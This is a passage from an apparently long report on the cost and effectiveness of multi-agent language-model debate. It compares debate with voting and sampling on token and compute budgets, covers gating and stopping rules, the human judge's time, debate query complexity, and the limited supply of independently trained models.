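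The closest thing to a test with separately trained debaters comes from peer debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models for debate, then has different models debate in groups of five. Groups that mixed Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B, two base models from Alibaba, averaged 52.4% after debating when the models had received only ordinary reinforcement learning. When both kinds of model had trained for debate, debating raised the mixed group's accuracy by 5.0 points, the largest gain of any mixture. The most accurate group, at 56.9%, combined two differently trained versions of Qwen3-4B. Training for debate can therefore carry over to unfamiliar partners, at least within one developer's family. However, these models were cooperating on an answer and had no judge to persuade.

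## What does it cost, and what puts it out of reach?

A debate costs more than the same number of separate answers because every model has to read what the others wrote. The difference is usually a few cents per question. The judge's time and the shortage of independently trained models are harder limits.

### Counting tokens

Providers charge more for output tokens, which a model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Suppose three models debate a 200-token question, and each answer takes 500 tokens. Each model first answers alone, then revises its answer twice, each time reading the question and all three latest answers. Together they write nine answers, or 4,500 output tokens. They read 600 input tokens before the first answers and 5,100 (3 × 1,700) in each of the two revision rounds, for a total of 10,800. A single answer from one model takes 500 output tokens and 200 input tokens.

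For K models, R revision rounds, a question of q tokens and answers of a tokens,

output = K(R + 1)a

input = K(R + 1)q + RK²a

The number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of models because each of K models reads K answers. Going from six models to twelve would double the tokens written, from 9,000 to 18,000, but raise the tokens read from 39,600 to 151,200. If the models reread the whole transcript in every round, the input also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

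Nine separate samples from one model give as many answers as the three-model debate and use the same 4,500 output tokens, but only 1,800 input tokens. How much more the debate costs depends on how much an input token counts relative to an output token. The last two rows of the table express everything in units of one input token.

| Measure | Debate | Nine samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 15,300 | 6,300 | 2.4 |
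| Price, if an output token costs five times as much | 33,300 | 24,300 | 1.4 |
| Computing time, if an output token takes 12.5 times as long | 67,050 | 58,050 | 1.2 |

The figure of 12.5 follows from the formulas and hardware described in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). A model can process its whole input at once, but it writes one token at a time and has to load its weights again for each one.

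*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) reports token prices ranging from cents to tens of dollars per million. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the debate costs about 10 cents, the nine samples 7 cents and a single answer less than 1 cent. The difference hardly matters for one contract, but a service that answers a million questions a day would pay roughly $100,000 a day for debates, compared with $8,000 for single answers.

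### Debate against sampling on one budget

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes a rule for comparing methods that use different amounts of resources. If a debate does no better than a method that used the same resources or fewer, the exchange was not worthwhile. If the debate does better, the gain counts only if the other method used at least as many resources. When resources are measured in total tokens, the example debate should therefore be compared with a vote among about 22 samples instead of nine.

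The rule is easy to apply to the experiments of Choi, Zhu and Li, because a vote on the opening answers is the first stage of a debate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five copies 74.7%, and the same five copies after debating 71.5%. The extra rounds used more tokens and lowered accuracy by about three points compared with the vote. The same paper audits nine studies of systems in which models communicate. Such a system beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did no better than a sampled baseline.

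Wunderlich and colleagues report a better result for debate. They tested copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions and matched the methods by estimated computing time, a measure that gives little weight to reading input. With up to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer, self-consistency peaked at 68.7%, debate at 70.0% and Mixture-of-Agents at 71.4%, compared with 64.3% for one answer. Self-consistency was the best choice up to about three times the computing time of one answer, and Mixture-of-Agents achieved most of its gain at about five times. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over self-consistency is uncertain. The choice of model mattered more than the method or the computing time, as a single answer from the 70B model beat every arrangement of the smaller 8B model, including some that needed more computing time.

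Debate does worst when a model's reading and writing must share a small token window. Nguyen and colleagues gave each copy of a model a fixed window for both. With a 3,000-token window, a 200-token question and 500-token messages, a model that reads messages from four peers has at most 800 tokens left for reasoning, compared with 2,800 for a model working alone. Across five small models and four tasks, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. Its lead over debate was 42 points with a 1,200-token window and less than one point with a 6,000-token window. Most current models have far larger windows, so this result applies mainly to small models and to systems with strict length limits.

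Larger groups of copies do not make the method worthwhile. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy revise its own answer alone, and their answers were no more accurate.

Those studies all used copies of the same model. Zhang and colleagues used different models in Heter-MAD but did not compare their debate with a vote among the same models. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using 80 teams of three small open models. No team contained two models of the same generation from one developer. Three rounds of debate scored 88.4% on average, and a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models scored 89.4%. Debate scored higher in only 83 of 320 comparisons.

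Ferreira and colleagues also compared debates among copies of one model with nine samples from that model. On the four tasks that a program could score, debate ranged from 0.9 points better to 2.3 points worse, and only the largest loss was statistically significant. Debate did much worse on a fifth task, writing biographies, with 55.6% of the checkable claims correct, compared with 64.6% for sampling. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. In an earlier version of the four-task comparison, debate was 1.8 points behind on average. The researchers then noticed that long transcripts were overflowing the models' context windows without producing an error, and the gap nearly vanished when they fixed this. Some older negative results might have the same fault.

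*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable test of debate between models from different developers. A Grok model from xAI, a small GPT model from OpenAI and a Mistral model debated for three rounds. The table gives accuracy, with cost relative to the full debate in brackets.

| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from each model, then a vote | 55.0% (27) | 58.7% (25) | 60.7% (24) |
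| More samples from all three, then a vote | 64.0% (108) | 62.7% (57) | 66.2% (79) |
| Full debate | 65.7% (100) | 67.5% (100) | 63.7% (100) |
| Debate with learned pruning | 68.2% (99) | 68.7% (98) | 66.3% (99) |

The rule above weakens the evidence for Ye and colleagues' conclusion that their pruned debate settles whether debate is worthwhile. The larger vote cost as much as the debates only on MATH-Hard. On GPQA it cost little more than half as much, so more samples might narrow its five-point deficit against the full debate. On MMLU-Pro it was cheaper and more accurate than the full debate, and it tied with the pruned one. Each test set also had only 100 questions.

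Still, the difference from the mixed teams of Ferreira and colleagues may be real. Those teams were right on almost nine questions in ten, so debate had few errors to correct, while MATH-Hard and GPQA are difficult for the three models in the panel. Wunderlich and colleagues likewise found that extra computing of any kind added 2 points on easy questions and 9 on hard ones. *WISE*, a 2025 paper on questions with images, also reports that mixed debates beat sampling at similar cost. A sensible default is to vote among separate answers, and to test debate on hard reasoning problems when the budget allows several answers per question.

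### Sending fewer messages and holding fewer debates

Designers can reduce how much debaters read by passing on only some of the messages. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a filter model picks the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the debaters, all copies of one small model, read only those. The filter removed up to 32% of the messages. Average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, and by more with a weaker model. But the debates took 3% to 14% longer because of the time needed to run the filter.

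Sending fewer messages doesn't always cut the cost much. Ye and colleagues' learned pruning improved accuracy but kept about 16 of the 18 possible links between answers, and it still cost more than 90% as much as a full debate. Limiting the length of the early answers saved more, because output costs the most. With such limits, their system scored 63.0% at 84% of the full debate's cost, while the full debate scored 62.2%. A vote among 12 samples from the same models scored 62.0% at 68% of that cost.

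Skipping the debate when the models already agree saves more tokens. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on only 1,048 of 4,900 questions, or 21%. If the three models in the token example disagreed that often and debated only then, they would use an average of about 4,900 tokens per question instead of 15,300. Models from different developers disagree more often, so skipping would save less. Kohli's nine judges, for instance, were unanimous on only 32% of the MNLI items.

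The drawback of this gate is that it never triggers a debate when the answers share the same mistake. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared a vote among three samples from Llama 3.1 8B with a debate between two copies of the model, using questions that require several facts. The debate corrected a wrong vote on 47 of 300 questions and overturned a correct one on 37 others.

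| Three samples | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 14% |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17% |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 3% |

One gate sent a question to debate only when all three samples differed, which happened for a quarter of the questions. It scored 45.0%, against 43.7% for debating every question and 40.3% for voting on every question, though its lead over debating every question could easily be chance. It also missed 31 of the 47 useful debates (66%), so disagreement is a better guide to where debate is safe than to where it is needed. The paper describes the missed cases as unanimous errors, but its own table shows that only 17 were unanimous and the other 14 were two-to-one splits.

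Other gates use different signals. *iMAD* (2025) trains a classifier to detect hesitation in a model's first answer. On medical exam questions, it used 62.7% fewer tokens than self-consistency and was 4.7% more accurate. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a system that extracts names and relations from text, ran 660 debates, compared with 4,766 for an earlier system.

Stopping a debate early loses little accuracy because most of the benefit comes from the first exchange. Ten of the mixed teams studied by Ferreira and colleagues averaged 84.6% before reading one another's answers and 87.2% after one exchange, with no further gain up to the fifth round. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) also found that accuracy stayed close to its peak from the second round to the fifth, while token use kept rising. In that study, a short fixed limit worked about as well as more elaborate stopping rules.

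Some stopping rules depend on the models' answers rather than a fixed number of rounds. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models stop when they agree, when both repeat their answers without agreeing, or when they keep swapping answers. Adding more debaters increased computation without clearly improving accuracy. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model scores the level of agreement after each round, and a statistical test on the scores determines whether the debate continues. According to the paper, such a rule limits computation but does not improve the answer. If the models agree on a wrong date in round one, the debate stops as early as it would if the date were right.

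### The judge's time

A human judge's time costs far more than tokens. A debate in the format used by Khan and colleagues, with two debaters, three rounds and 150 words per argument, contains up to 900 words. At 225 words a minute, a judge needs four minutes to read 900 words, not counting time to think or check quotations. At $60 an hour, those four minutes cost $4, forty times the token cost of the three-model debate above. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave model judges almost all the benefit of a full debate, and a critique would also take a human judge less time to read.

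The theoretical estimate is much more optimistic. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across both the question and the transcript, to decide a debate correctly.

Their main construction applies the idea behind doubly-efficient debate to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer to a question.

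1. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate.
2. The other debater, Bob, either accepts the computation or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits: the gate's output and its two inputs.

The judge therefore needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, that is 33 bits. The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning when deciding the debate would otherwise take a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that every problem efficient debates can decide needs only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. Doubling the question's length then adds at most a fixed number of bits. The count cannot fall much further, because a judge needs at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of the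 question.

Thirty-three bits are about four letters of text, but judging that much information could still take days of work. Thirty of the bits only give the location of the disputed step, and the other three are quick to check because a gate follows a known rule. Human questions seldom break down into such rules. If the disputed step is whether the control group in a medical trial was comparable to the treated group, the verdict is one bit, but an expert may need an afternoon to reach it. The bit count also excludes the length of the transcript. In the example, Alice writes a billion values, and Bob has to find the faulty one.

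Where debaters cannot write out or check everything, the number of judgements can be large. The random-checking protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues needed 293 human judgements in its three-level example. At half an hour each, they would take nearly 150 hours, or about a month of one person's work, for one answer. That is far less work than checking almost a million claims, but it would be worthwhile only for questions important enough to justify the time.

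### The supply of independent models

Everything so far assumes that the models already exist. Creating a new one that is among the most capable available is far more expensive than any debate. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Less ambitious runs can be much cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and failed experiments.

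Few organisations can afford such runs, so the pools that researchers assemble contain more models than developers. Chen's 67 models came from 21 providers, and the 15 models tested on Colombian law came from 12 developers. Only some of those developers have a model near the frontier, and adding weaker models for variety can lower a system's score. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a Mixture-of-Agents system with three large models scored 70.1%, while one with three large and two small models scored 67.5%, although all of those models were related.

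Paying for a separate training run does not guarantee independent errors. A developer may spend heavily on new weights but train them on much the same web pages as its rivals, or distil a rival's answers to save money. By the formula for effective votes, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are worth 1.99 independent votes, and a tenth judge of the same kind raises that to 2.02. If the tenth judge cost a hundred million dollars to train, that money would have added about a fortieth of a vote, though the model might be valuable for other reasons. A model whose errors were independent of the others' would add far more to the panel, but a developer can find out whether they are independent only by testing the finished model.

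### Renting, downloading or training

Most users will rent. Laddha and colleagues give the cost of N verdicts from a rented judge as

N × (α × input tokens + β × output tokens)

where α and β are the prices per token. At the prices used earlier, a million verdicts on texts of 1,000 tokens cost about $3,150 if the judge replies in 10 tokens. If it reasons for 8,192 tokens each time, they cost about $126,000. In their tests of small judges with access to the solutions, the short replies were at least as accurate on mathematics for 8 of 13 judges, while longer reasoning won on general questions for 8 of 13. A user can therefore save a great deal by measuring how much reasoning the judge needs.

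Renting models has drawbacks besides price. Any confidential text leaves the user's network, and it may go to three companies if the panel uses models from three developers. In a debate, each company's model also receives what the other models wrote about that text. Adding models from more developers to increase independence therefore means trusting more companies. Providers' terms also commonly forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. This could prevent a developer from using a rival's rented model as the opponent or judge in debate training, even where ordinary use is allowed.

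Debate also takes longer because its rounds run one after another, and each round ends only when the slowest model has answered. If three models take 10, 12 and 30 seconds per answer, three rounds take 90 seconds, while nine separate answers requested at the same time would be ready in 30.

Rented models also change or disappear. Ye and colleagues lost access to Grok 4.1 during their study and replaced it with Grok 4.3. On the mathematics test, the Grok member's own score fell from 48.5% to 41.2%, and the full debate's score fell from 65.7% to 62.2%. Laddha and colleagues warn that providers may also update a model without telling users, in which case an earlier check of the judge is weak evidence about the judge now in use. Users can guard against this by regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions with known answers.

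Downloading models with open weights avoids several of these problems. The text stays in-house, the version doesn't change, and someone else has paid for the training. But the user needs the hardware to run them. Wunderlich and colleagues used a machine with eight data-centre chips for their 70B model, even after compressing its weights to about 35 gigabytes. Copies of one model can share those weights and answer in one batch, while three different models of that size need three sets in memory, so using different models costs more than you would expect from the token count.

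Training its own model gives an organisation the most control, including over the data, but most organisations cannot do it. Fine-tuning an open model is affordable, but the new model is derived from the original and probably keeps many of its errors. A developer that already has a frontier model faces a hard choice between a rival's model, which it cannot inspect, and a second model of its own, which its staff would probably build with familiar data and methods.

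### What cheaper computing would change

If computing became ten times cheaper, the example debate would cost a cent, and designers would no longer need to limit which models read each other's messages to save money. Larger context windows would give models enough room to both read and reason. But sampling would become cheaper too, so debate would gain no cost advantage over a vote. More organisations could afford to train models of today's standard, which would widen the choice of panel members. Frontier models might remain limited to as few developers as before, because the leading developers have so far used cheaper computing to train larger models.

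Each round of a debate has to wait for the one before, so faster chips would shorten it, but more chips would not help much. More chips also would not make it safe to send a confidential contract to three companies. A system that starts a debate only when the models disagree would still skip it when they all give the same wrong answer. More chips would let developers train more models, but if they used the same web pages and each other's outputs, the new models would probably still share many errors. An expert would also still need an afternoon to decide whether a control group was comparable.
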